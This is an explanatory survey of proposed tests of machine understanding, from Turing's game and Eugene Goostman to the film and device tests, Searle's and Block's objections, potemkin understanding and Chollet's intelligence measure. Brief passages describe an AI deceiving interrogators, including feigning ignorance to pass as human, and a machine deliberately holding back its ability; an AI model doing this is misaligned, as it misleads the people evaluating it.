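# Testing machine understanding with open-ended tasks: unfamiliar devices, unprompted film-watching and similar proposals

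## What the tests ask for and where they came from

The device test and the film test are two informal proposals for finding out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system understands the world. In the device test, an examiner gives the system an unfamiliar piece of hardware, and the system has to work out what it is, make it work and use it. In the film test, the system watches an unfamiliar film and then says what happened, who the characters were and what they wanted. Some people add that the system should do these things unprompted, meaning without being asked for that particular action.

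Neither task has a list of right answers. Someone who finds an unlabelled circuit board in a drawer may read the numbers on its chips, look for a manual, or plug it in and watch, and an examiner could not list every acceptable approach in advance. Two attentive viewers will describe the same film in different words and may disagree about a character's motive. Both tasks also run over time, so the system has to use what it learned earlier in what it does later. The device test also requires action in the physical world. The film test requires less, mainly when the system must also find the film, start it and keep watching on its own.

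A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as text, images or sound, into an output. A large language model is one trained mainly on text. On its own, a model produces one answer and stops. For longer work, engineers surround it with software called a harness, which gives it tools, memory and instructions and controls when it runs. A model that works in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result before choosing the next, is an agent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. An open-ended task is one for which nobody can list every acceptable outcome and route beforehand, so its results depend far more on the judge than those of a task with an answer key. The Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, depends entirely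 on its judges, and discontent with it led to many of the later proposals.

### Turing's game and the chatbot from Odessa

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator only has to tell a machine from a human.

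Turing chose typing because it separates intellectual capacities from physical ones. The interrogator may ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move. In Turing's example, the player pauses for about thirty seconds over an addition and gets it wrong, as a person might. The players may boast of their strength, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", whereas the device test requires one.

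Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Sixty-four years later, the organisers of a contest treated that figure as a pass mark. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the test at the Royal Society in London by convincing 33 per cent of 30 judges that it was human. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a human and a program at the same time for five minutes. Goostman's creator, Vladimir Veselov, explained that the program posed as a 13-year-old boy because the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he did not know everything.

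The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied within days, in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). He argued that Turing's criterion was indistinguishability, so the program would have passed only if the judges had done no better than chance at identifying it. They identified it correctly almost 70 per cent of the time. One of the judges estimated that the time limit and the slow system left room for only four or five exchanges with each partner. Shieber also traced Goostman's methods to ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating the user's statements with the pronouns changed. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, the program put off choosing and asked where he was from. It answered that a camel has "something between 2 and 4" legs, and later gave the same answer for an ant.

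Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, thought the Turing test itself was flawed. In NPR's *Moving Beyond The Turing Test To Judge Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he called it "kind of a gullibility test", which a program could survive for five minutes through misdirection and sarcasm. In Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he made the more general point that the rules reward deception whatever the machine knows, because a machine asked whether it has feelings must lie to win.

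Language models have since passed the Turing test, but this complaint still applies. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 five-minute games in which each interrogator talked to a human and an AI system side by side and had to decide which was the human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 per cent of its games when it was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and in 36 per cent when it was not given that persona. They chose ELIZA in 23 per cent. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, and the reason they gave most often for their verdicts was linguistic style. Gaps in a player's knowledge were among the more reliable signs of a human, so a model could still improve its chances by pretending not to know something, such as how many legs a camel has.

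The result also depends on the set-up. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) describes a three-player game with no time limit, which the older GPT-4-Turbo did not pass. The two experiments used different models, so they do not contradict each other, but the rise from 36 to 73 per cent came from instructions alone. Jones and Bergen still think Turing's format has an advantage over most benchmarks, because the interrogator can follow up a weak answer and ask questions that nobody wrote beforehand. The people who set out to replace the test wanted to keep that freedom without rewarding bluffing.

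### The search for replacements

The film test began with Marcus's own proposal, made in a 2014 post for *The New Yorker* soon after the Goostman contest. He proposed a program that could watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it. He reasoned that a viewer has to build up ideas over time about what a character does and wants, and that a stock of canned jokes would not help.

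Francesca Rossi, who then headed the organisation behind a major international AI conference, read the post and suggested that they make the test a reality. Together they recruited the roboticist Manuela Veloso. They first looked for a single successor to Turing's test, but soon dropped the idea because they thought intelligence has many parts and no single event could measure it, just as no single event could measure athletic ability. In January 2015, about 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, during the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), to plan a set of contests. Nautilus' *Goodbye, Turing Test; Bring on the Turing Decathlon* quotes a participant, Doug Lenat, complaining that the old test covered "one narrow sliver of human intelligence".

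The association's *AI Magazine* devoted its spring 2016 issue to the proposals. In their introduction, *Beyond the Turing Test*, Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016) describe ideas ranging from school science exams to a machine that could make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Praveen Paritosh and Marcus developed the film idea into a "comprehension challenge", with open-ended questions about films, videos, podcasts and stories.

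The most fully worked-out contest, the Winograd Schema Challenge, was much narrower. In each question, the program must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. Choosing correctly takes some knowledge of councils and protests, yet each question has one right answer and a program can mark it. In 2016 four systems attempted 60 such questions, and the best got 58 per cent right, against a passing grade of 90 per cent. Ernest Davis, one of the challenge's designers, said the drawback was that good questions of this kind are hard to come up with.

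Charles Ortiz proposed a construction challenge. A robot would first assemble a structure from parts, following spoken, written or drawn instructions. It would then build increasingly difficult things from toy blocks, such as a house followed by an attached garage, and explain what it had done. Like the device test, this combines perception, language and action. Ortiz acknowledged that the test would be cumbersome and that a simulation would only approximate a world in which objects slip. He thought cheating would be almost impossible unless someone posted instructions on the internet for building everything ever built. That defence is weaker now because language models learn from web text, which includes many building instructions.

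The proposals also differed on who should judge. Murray Campbell of IBM, who worked on a battery of tests called the I-athlon, wanted computers to do the scoring to avoid human bias. Computer scoring suits a translation exercise better than a task like building a garage from blocks, where someone first has to decide what counts as a garage.

### Five tasks and a wager

The film test came back in 2022 as part of a bet. Elon Musk had said that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, and predicted that in 2029 no AI would be able to do the following:

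1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, an extension of Steve Wozniak's remark about a robot making coffee in a strange house;
4. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by working with a non-expert user;
5. turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can verify.

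Marcus adapted the list from work with Ernest Davis and ordered it from what most people find easy to what takes expertise. He offered Musk a $100,000 bet, which Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five. In 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to manage all three. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that other backers had raised the pool to $500,000 and that Musk had not replied.

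Much of the difficulty comes from the word "arbitrary". Earlier in the same letter, Marcus argued that current techniques do well where data are plentiful and badly on rare events, which people can often reason their way through. A kitchen that nobody chose in advance is full of small rare events. But the five tasks (watching, reading, cooking, coding and proof) have little in common as tests. Only cooking needs a body. Software can check the steps of a formal proof, while a person has to decide whether an account of a character's motives is accurate. A system could satisfy the three-of-five rule with the novel, code and proof tasks alone.

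### Relatives of the device test

The device test has no known originator and no standard published wording. Two writers proposed similar ideas. George Hotz, who works on driver-assistance software at comma.ai, wrote on his blog, geohot, in September 2022 that there could be "good universal code that can run on any robot" and learn to control it without breaking it. He argued that engineers cannot put every bump, patch of snow or banana peel into a simulator, so the learning has to happen on the machine itself. He pointed to a robot dog at Berkeley that had learned to walk in 20 minutes of live training. He also warned that starting over is far harder in the real world than in simulation. The same would be true for an agent that burns out the only copy of a device.

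Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, put a similar idea into a short FAQ, *Artificial General Intelligence*, which other posts were citing by March 2024. The abilities he expects of future AI include "piloting teleoperated robots with great skill after very little practice". Hotz described an engineering goal and Byrnes an expectation, but neither proposed a test or a pass mark. Both had robots in mind, whereas the device test could use a label printer or a radio receiver, and neither mentions that test's first step, finding out what the object is. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, does provide a human standard for comparison, estimating that a person given the controls of most machines becomes passable within a few hours and proficient within months.

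A related but more formal proposal is the MacGyver Test, named after a television hero who escapes from trouble with paper clips and rubber bands. In *The MacGyver Test*, Sarathy and Scheutz (2017) define an agent's world W as all the states and actions that its sensors and motors allow, and Σ as the smaller part of W that the agent currently knows about. A MacGyver problem is one whose goal the agent can reach from its starting state within W but not within Σ. The agent therefore has to enlarge Σ first, by exploring, observing or taking advice. In their example, a robot must tighten a screw without a screwdriver and has to discover that a coin will do.

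This definition makes unfamiliarity relative to the agent. The same screw is a MacGyver problem for one robot but routine for another that already knows the coin trick. To set such a problem on purpose, an examiner has to know what is in Σ. Sarathy and Scheutz could write that down for a toy robot with a handful of actions, but nobody can do so for a model that has learned from a large part of the web.

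Researchers have nevertheless begun to connect such models to machines. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) expects many language models to be tested in 2026 on operating a robot as a tool, and judges that the old objections, such as slow responses and poor spatial sense, are losing force. Other recent proposals involve only computer work. In Andrew Ng's "Turing-AGI Test", from *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a judge designs several days of such work for a machine or a skilled professional.

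| Task | Proposer | Year | What it was meant to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass for a human in typed conversation | Turing | 1950 | An answerable substitute for "Can machines think?" |
| Watch a film or broadcast and answer questions | Marcus | 2014 | Comprehension that builds up over time |
| Build structures from parts and explain them | Charles Ortiz | 2016 | Language, perception, reasoning and action together |
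| Solve a problem that present knowledge cannot solve | Sarathy and Scheutz | 2017 | Resourcefulness |
| Manage three of five tasks: film, novel, kitchen, code, proof | Marcus, with Ernest Davis | 2022 | Generality |
| Run on any robot and learn to control it | George Hotz | 2022 | An engineering goal: learning on the machine itself |
| Pilot teleoperated robots after little practice | Steven Byrnes | By 2024 | An expectation about future AI, with no test attached |
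| Carry out several days of computer work | Andrew Ng | 2026 | Ability to do knowledge work |
| Identify, start and use an unfamiliar device | No known originator | Unknown | Practical understanding of the physical world |

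## What success at a task can show about understanding

Suppose an examiner hands an AI system an unlabelled radio receiver, and half an hour later the receiver is playing a local station. One onlooker says the system understood the receiver, while another says it only got the receiver to work. They may agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether the system understood the receiver, because people use the word "understand" in at least three senses.

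### Three senses of "understanding"

In the behavioural sense, a system understands something if it is disposed to respond correctly to it in many situations, including untested ones. A system that understands the receiver could also cope with a flat battery or a broken aerial, and could predict what turning a knob would do. After a film, it could answer questions about any scene, and about what would have happened if a letter had arrived a day earlier. Each success is a sample of that disposition. If the system keeps responding correctly however the examiner varies the task, there is nothing more to find out about whether it understands in this sense.

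Understanding in the internal-model sense requires a system to represent a thing's parts and how they affect one another, and to use that representation to produce its responses. Two systems with the same score could then differ, because one works from such a model and the other from remembered answers. Their mistakes should differ too. Someone who mistakes the aerial socket for a power socket will go wrong at every step that involves that socket and do well elsewhere. A viewer who has confused two brothers will misread all their later scenes in the same way. Scattered errors with no common cause suggest that the answers don't come from a single model.

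In the grounded sense of understanding, words mean something to a system only through their connection with perceiving and acting. The device test provides better evidence of this kind of understanding than the film test, because the system has to connect "socket" with something it can see and push a plug into. A film provides sights and sounds but nothing to act on, and a system that works only from the subtitles does not get the sights and sounds either.

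### The argument from success

People who propose these tests usually want to learn about something inside the system. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, complained that Eugene Goostman's success revealed little about "what was under the hood". The reasoning from success to understanding has four steps:

1. No system can do the task reliably without understanding.
2. This system did the task reliably.
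3. No shortcut, hidden help or purpose-built module explains its success.
4. Therefore the system understands.

Step 3 is there because people already suspect that step 1 has exceptions, in which something does the task without understanding it. The philosophical objections concern exceptions that no examiner could detect from behaviour, while the practical ones concern exceptions that a careful examiner might catch.

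In step 2, a few successes prove little. A system that gets half of all devices working has a one-in-eight chance of managing three in a row. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate of only about 74 per cent. That calculation assumes that the examiner draws the devices at random from a larger collection. If all ten are radios, the result doesn't show how the system would do with a label printer.

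### Searle's room and Block's recordings

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that success does not require understanding. His target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which did something close to the film test with very short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story does not mention this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about what happens in restaurants.

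Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's, yet he would not understand a word of the story. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it does not understand the story either.

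Some researchers at Berkeley replied that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that nothing in the system was outside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. His critics could say that the memorised program forms a second system within him, which does understand it. Searle thought this begged the question. The only reason to believe that the second system understands is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough to show understanding.

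Another reply to Searle, from Yale, is closer to the device test. It places the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs that can walk about and hammer nails. Searle first pointed out that this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. The robot could plug in a radio and tune it while the man inside only matched shapes.

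Searle's conclusion depends on what a program is, not on how well the robot performs, so anyone who accepts it will learn nothing about a computer's understanding from any score on the device test. Searle did, however, accept behaviour as evidence. If a robot behaved like a human over a wide range of situations, and he knew nothing more about it, he would find it rational to credit it with a mind. He would withdraw that judgement if he learned that a formal program accounted for the behaviour.

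Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) made a narrower objection. Block accepted that a machine could be intelligent, but described an unintelligent one that behaves as if it were intelligent. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. A very large team of programmers records all those in which one party always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recordings that begin with that sentence, picks one and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it looks for recordings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine replies sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

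Block extended the idea to robots. A robot's eye could work like a film camera that produces grids of black and white dots. A grid of a given size allows a finite number of pictures, and so a finite number of picture sequences in a given time. Programmers could in principle record a sensible movement for every sequence. A robot that followed this record would pass the device test with any radio the examiner chose.

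The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubted that Block's machine is as trivial as it looks. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing a calculation with a table of its results. In principle, an automatic procedure could do the same to a program that modelled a human mind, producing a table that gave the same replies. McDermott argued that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program. Block could reply that the conversion removes the processing that made the original intelligent. Both positions depend on how the table was made and how it works, and an examiner cannot observe either by watching the robot tune a radio.

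### The case for adding a body

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Stevan Harnad (1991) argued that Searle had refuted only the typed version of Turing's test. Harnad proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must do everything that people can do with real objects and other people, and people must be unable to tell its behavior from a person's.

Harnad's case for the body begins with how words get their meaning. Someone trying to learn a language only from a dictionary written in that language will go from one meaningless string of symbols to another. Some words need a connection to something other than words, and Harnad thought that seeing and handling objects provided it. He called this the symbol grounding problem.

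He also argued that Searle's thought experiment fails for a robot with sensors. The experiment works because Searle can do everything the computer does, but a robot that sees also has sensors that turn light into signals. If Searle receives only the signals, he is not doing everything the robot does, so his failure to see doesn't show that the robot can't. If he does the sensors' job by looking at the objects himself, he sees them. This reply is stronger for seeing than for understanding Chinese, since a person can look at a hamburger without knowing which symbol stands for it. But someone who saw a hamburger each time a certain symbol arrived could begin to work out what the symbol meant, and Harnad's account of grounding depends on connections of that kind.

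Harnad found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about the world "till doomsday" without ever having encountered any objects. In games that Jones and Bergen ran in 2025, interrogators often took a language model for a human, which counts against him to some extent. But the games lasted only five minutes and could not show whether the words meant anything to the model.

Harnad's argument in *Minds, Machines and Turing* gives less support to the device test than it first seems to. The paper ranks tests from "toy" fragments of human ability, through conversation, to everything a body can do. Getting a radio to work and following a film are both fragments. Harnad compared models of such fragments to laws of motion that hold only for some objects in some situations. There are endlessly many of these laws, and most are wrong. A robot could likewise handle a radio by methods that would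 fail with almost everything else. Harnad also acknowledged that no test, including his own, can guarantee that a body has a mind.

### How large Block's table would have to be

A body makes it much harder to build Block's machine. Block considered the objection that there are too many conversations to record. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words, a figure he chose arbitrarily, a conversation of 100 sentences could go in 10<sup>1500</sup> ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he was refuting a definition of intelligence, and for that the machine only had to be logically possible. But an examiner testing a real robot wants to know whether that robot could be such a machine.

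Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation the table could cover. Each extra bit of information in the conversation doubles the number of possible conversations. If the store holds N bits and talk carries β bits per second, the table therefore runs out after about

t = log<sub>2</sub>(N) / β seconds.

Shieber set β at about 16.7 bits per second, assuming speech at 200 words a minute and five bits per word. For N, he imagined a store the size of the universe that held one bit in every cube with sides of one Planck length, a unit vastly smaller than an atom. The table would cover 36.6 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times as old, and so ten times as large in this calculation, the table would cover only 0.6 seconds more. Signals also have to cross the store in time for the reply, which reduces the limit to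 about 27 seconds. A table in a store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, would cover less than six seconds.

The arithmetic in Shieber's calculation about conversation also applies to a robot. In 36.6 seconds, talk carries about 610 bits. One of Block's 25-by-25 dot pictures has 625 dots, so there are more possible pictures than the universe-sized store has bits. Real scenes are much more regular than random dots, so the table would need to cover fewer pictures, but even heavily compressed video normally takes thousands of bits per second. No robot could spend half an hour with an unfamiliar radio by looking up every movement in a complete table.

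This rules out only a complete table. Block suggested that a hybrid, with a modest number of recorded conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. A program could also combine stored instructions for common radios with a few rules for adapting them. Such a program would be small enough to build, so the examiner has to check whether the machine works this way.

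### Clever Hans and hidden help

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Hans seemed to do arithmetic. He answered questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans succeeded only when he could see a person who knew the answer. As he reached the right number, people made small movements, and Hans stopped tapping. His owner had not cheated, and the spectators did not know they were helping.

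An examiner can give the same sort of help in the device test. An examiner who knows that the object is a radio receiver can reveal that a cable is wrong by asking, "Are you sure about that cable?" Pfungst's remedy was to use questioners who did not know the answer. In the device test, one person could choose the device and another, who had never seen it, could supervise.

Test material can also contain clues to the answers. The pronoun questions in the Winograd Schema Challenge were meant to require common sense, but Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* reports that they contain statistical clues, so a system may answer correctly without knowing anything about councils and protests. In the film test, the examiner can withhold the film and see how many questions the system still gets right, a score called a blind baseline. Marcus added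 that reviews often appear on the web within hours of a popular broadcast, so examiners would have to keep writing new questions and prevent the system from looking up the answers.

Block gave a more deliberate case of borrowed ability. A man called Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games are excellent evidence of the grandmasters' intelligence, but not of his own. An AI system does something similar if it finds a forum post about the exact device used in the test and follows the instructions line by line. People use manuals too, though, and following a poor manual for a slightly different model can take a lot of understanding. The examiner needs to decide before the test which sources the system may use, and needs a record afterwards of what it read.

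### The bolted-on module

Once an examiner has named a task, engineers can add a component to the system just for that task. They could connect a language model that cannot catch a ball to a program that predicts the ball's path and moves an arm to meet it. The combination would catch balls, but the examiner would learn nothing new about the language model. Some people therefore think success counts only if the system acquired the skill without a special component.

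That rule is too strict, because it might also exclude humans. Much of our vision and control of movement seems to depend on specialised parts of the brain, which conscious reasoning could not replace. It also doesn't matter in itself that engineers designed the component. Block held that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as people do even when they owe much of theirs to their parents' efforts. He objected to a machine whose designers had already worked out the particular replies.

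How much success at a task shows about understanding depends on how much of the task the designers solved in advance. Suppose they add a component that reads the numbers on chips, finds the matching data sheets and tries the standard ways of connecting to the chips. It would handle many circuit boards but be useless with a mechanical sewing machine. If they extended it until it could handle almost any device, it would have the ability the test was meant to detect, and calling it a module would no longer be much of an objection. This is close to the view of the AI researcher François Chollet, who judges intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

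Harnad doubted that designers could get far by adding parts in this way. He thought that perception and action might have to shape the symbols from the start, and might not work as peripherals to a machine that did the real thinking. A system that did well with a wide range of devices would test this engineering prediction. An examiner who wants to rule out a tailored component can keep the choice of device secret, and can follow a success with a task that uses the same principle but needs different steps.

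### Potemkin understanding

Even with these precautions, there is a problem with inferring understanding from success. When a student passes an exam, we assume they can also do related things that were not on it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the same assumption is justified for language models.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" starts from the observation that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of the concept, and calls the correct interpretation f\*. A keystone set is a smallest set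 of examples S for which any human interpretation that agrees with f\* on S must agree with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with f\* on all of S but differs from it somewhere else. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. An exam written for humans is a valid test of a model if the model can misunderstand things only in the ways that humans do.

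In the main experiment, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the Shakespearean sonnet, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. For each concept a model had defined correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify examples, generate new ones under certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example.

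| Task | Failure rate over all seven models | Lowest for one model | Highest for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an example (rescaled, so that guessing gives 1) | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Generate an example | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The classification error rate of 0.55 means that the models got about 28 per cent of the classifications wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the raw error rate so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, would score 1. In one example of a failed generation task, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

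The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query to classify what they had produced. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, scores averaged 0.22 but ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. Such inconsistency is evidence against a single internal model of the concept, because a system with a stable but wrong model would still classify its own examples consistently.

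The main weakness of the study is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often humans make the same errors. They only give examples of failures that they think a person who understood the concept would avoid. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical review on LessWrong, makes this objection but still accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly. The review halves all three error rates, to between 20 and 30 per cent, but Mancoridis and colleagues describe rescaling only the classification scores, so the failure rates for generating and editing were probably close to 40 per cent. Some of the labels are debatable, because the researchers relied on the judgement of behavioural scientists to decide, for instance, whether a Reddit post displays a psychological bias. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not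 hold for current ones.

The point about human and non-human errors does not depend on these rates. Someone who identifies a strange radio, finds the right power supply and tunes in a station can almost certainly also say what will happen when the battery runs down. We expect this because of our experience with people, and nobody has that experience with a new kind of machine. Adding more questions to the exam may not help much. When Mancoridis and colleagues required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, success on ten further questions rose only modestly. The result favours the device test over an oral exam about devices, because the device test requires the system to use its knowledge and not only state it.

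### What looking inside can add

Information about how a system works can rule out explanations that its behaviour leaves open. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* considers a sealed box that returns an output for every input. A finite number of trials cannot show whether the program inside calculates the answers or looks them up. Knowing the program's size can settle the question, because a table must grow with the number of inputs, while a program that calculates can stay the same length. A language model is too small to contain Block's complete table, but it may still have memorised the manual for a particular radio.

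Researchers can also look for an internal model directly by searching a system's internal activity for a state that tracks some fact, such as whether a switch is on. They then alter that state and check whether the system's answers and actions change to match. If they do, this is evidence that the system uses the representation. A correct answer alone could not provide that evidence. Even a clear result would not persuade Searle, who could say that the representation is one more formal symbol. It would carry more weight with Block, who objected to one kind of processing and not to programs in general.

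### What failure shows

A failed test can also have several explanations. Block distinguished a disposition to behave intelligently from a capacity to do so. A paralysed person or a machine with a blown fuse may have the capacity without being able to use it. A machine may also hold back because it has been programmed to believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest. An AI system might refuse to apply power to an unknown device because its instructions forbid risky actions, and the examiner would not learn whether it knew which wire was live.

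In the device test, the camera may be too coarse to read the lettering on a chip, the gripper may be too clumsy to push in a small plug, or the system may lose its notes and repeat a step that has already failed. A system watching a film may receive only a few frames per minute and miss the moment when one character hides a letter. Some of the potemkin failures may have similar causes. Language models take in text as chunks of characters, not sounds, which may make rhymes harder for them but would not explain mistakes in game theory.

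An examiner can separate these causes by removing one obstacle at a time. A magnified photograph makes up for poor eyesight, a written log for poor memory, and a human assistant for clumsy hands. If the system then succeeds, the obstacle was at least part of the problem. But using an assistant brings back the Clever Hans problem. A person told to "connect the cable" will turn the plug the right way round without being asked, and so supply some of the practical knowledge the test was supposed to measure. Someone who holds the grounded view may also refuse to treat clumsy hands as a mere obstacle, because on that view skilled handling is part of understanding a device.

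A test can also be so hard that failing it shows nothing. *Peeking Behind the Screen* argues that the Turing test has this problem. It claims that a sufficiently rigorous interrogator could expose anything that had not lived a human life in a human body, so Harnad's robot version is unnecessary and the typed version is already too hard to be useful. The paper compares it to a test of strength that requires people to lift a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who lifted the rock would certainly be strong, but a weightlifter and a child would both fail.

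## Unfamiliar kitchens and unfamiliar games: what makes a task new

The device test and the film test both require something unfamiliar, as do making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and playing a computer game without instructions. The examiner wants to see the system work something out rather than repeat what it has already learned, so the task must be new to the system. A task can be new in several ways.

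### New objects, new kinds and new situations

Suppose a household robot has trained in a hundred kitchens and now enters another. The kettle may be absent from its training data, although the robot has seen thousands like it. Another object may be of a kind it has never seen, such as a moka pot, which sits on the stove and pushes hot water up through the coffee, when the robot has only seen electric coffee machines. Or every object may be ordinary, but in a situation the developers did not foresee, such as a kettle in the dishwasher or sugar in a jar marked "coffee".

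These kinds of newness can occur separately. The jar of sugar poses a problem even though it involves no new object, and most new kettles pose no problem.

Results on a benchmark called PHYRE show how much it can matter whether a task is a new example of a familiar kind or a new kind altogether. In its simulated two-dimensional puzzles, the player places a red ball, then the simulation runs by itself, and the player succeeds if two particular objects end up touching. The designers wrote 25 templates and made 100 puzzles from each by varying details such as position and size. Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, report that a standard learning program scored 77 per cent on new puzzles from templates it had practised on, but only 37 per cent on puzzles from other templates. (The score gives more credit for solving a puzzle in few attempts.) In a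 harder version with two balls, another program dropped from 77 to 24 per cent. These programs date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The laws of physics were the same throughout, yet an examiner who used only new puzzles from old templates would have greatly overestimated how adaptable the programs were.

Whether a task is new also depends on what the system's developers know. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations the system has not met before, from developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. If an engineer who owns a moka pot writes instructions for a robot to use one, the robot may succeed with the first moka pot it encounters, but the engineer did the adapting.

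Chollet also ranked systems by how far they can go beyond what they know. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position does not generalize at all, because nothing about the game is uncertain. A program that recognises cats in new photographs can handle new examples of a known task, which he called local generalization. Broad generalization covers a whole family of tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. Extreme generalization covers new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet gave the coffee test as an example of broad generalization, and in 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had reached that level.

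An examiner cannot know everything a model has learned from the web, but can invent tasks and keep them secret. These tasks will be new, though the model may have trained on thousands of similar ones.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a good human player must be good at learning, but a chess program may be unable to learn anything else. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks go beyond that experience.

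To write this as a formula, he needed a way to measure knowledge. He used algorithmic complexity, written H, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Let S be the shortest program that does a task well enough. H(S) measures how much information S contains, and H(S | X) measures how much of it is still missing if one already has X. The formula uses three quantities:

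- Prior knowledge, P, is the share of S that the system contains at the start: P = [H(S) − H(S | system at start)] / H(S).
- Experience, E, is the relevant information that the system receives in training and does not yet have, added up over all the steps of training and divided by H(S).
- Generalization difficulty, G, is the share of S that is still missing if one has both the starting system and R, the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training: G = H(S | R, system at start) / H(S).

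In simplified form, the intelligence of a system is

I = average over tasks of [V × G / (P + E)],

where V is the value that the examiner places on reaching the required skill at a task. The full formula also weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a system loses credit if it reaches the required skill only some of the time.

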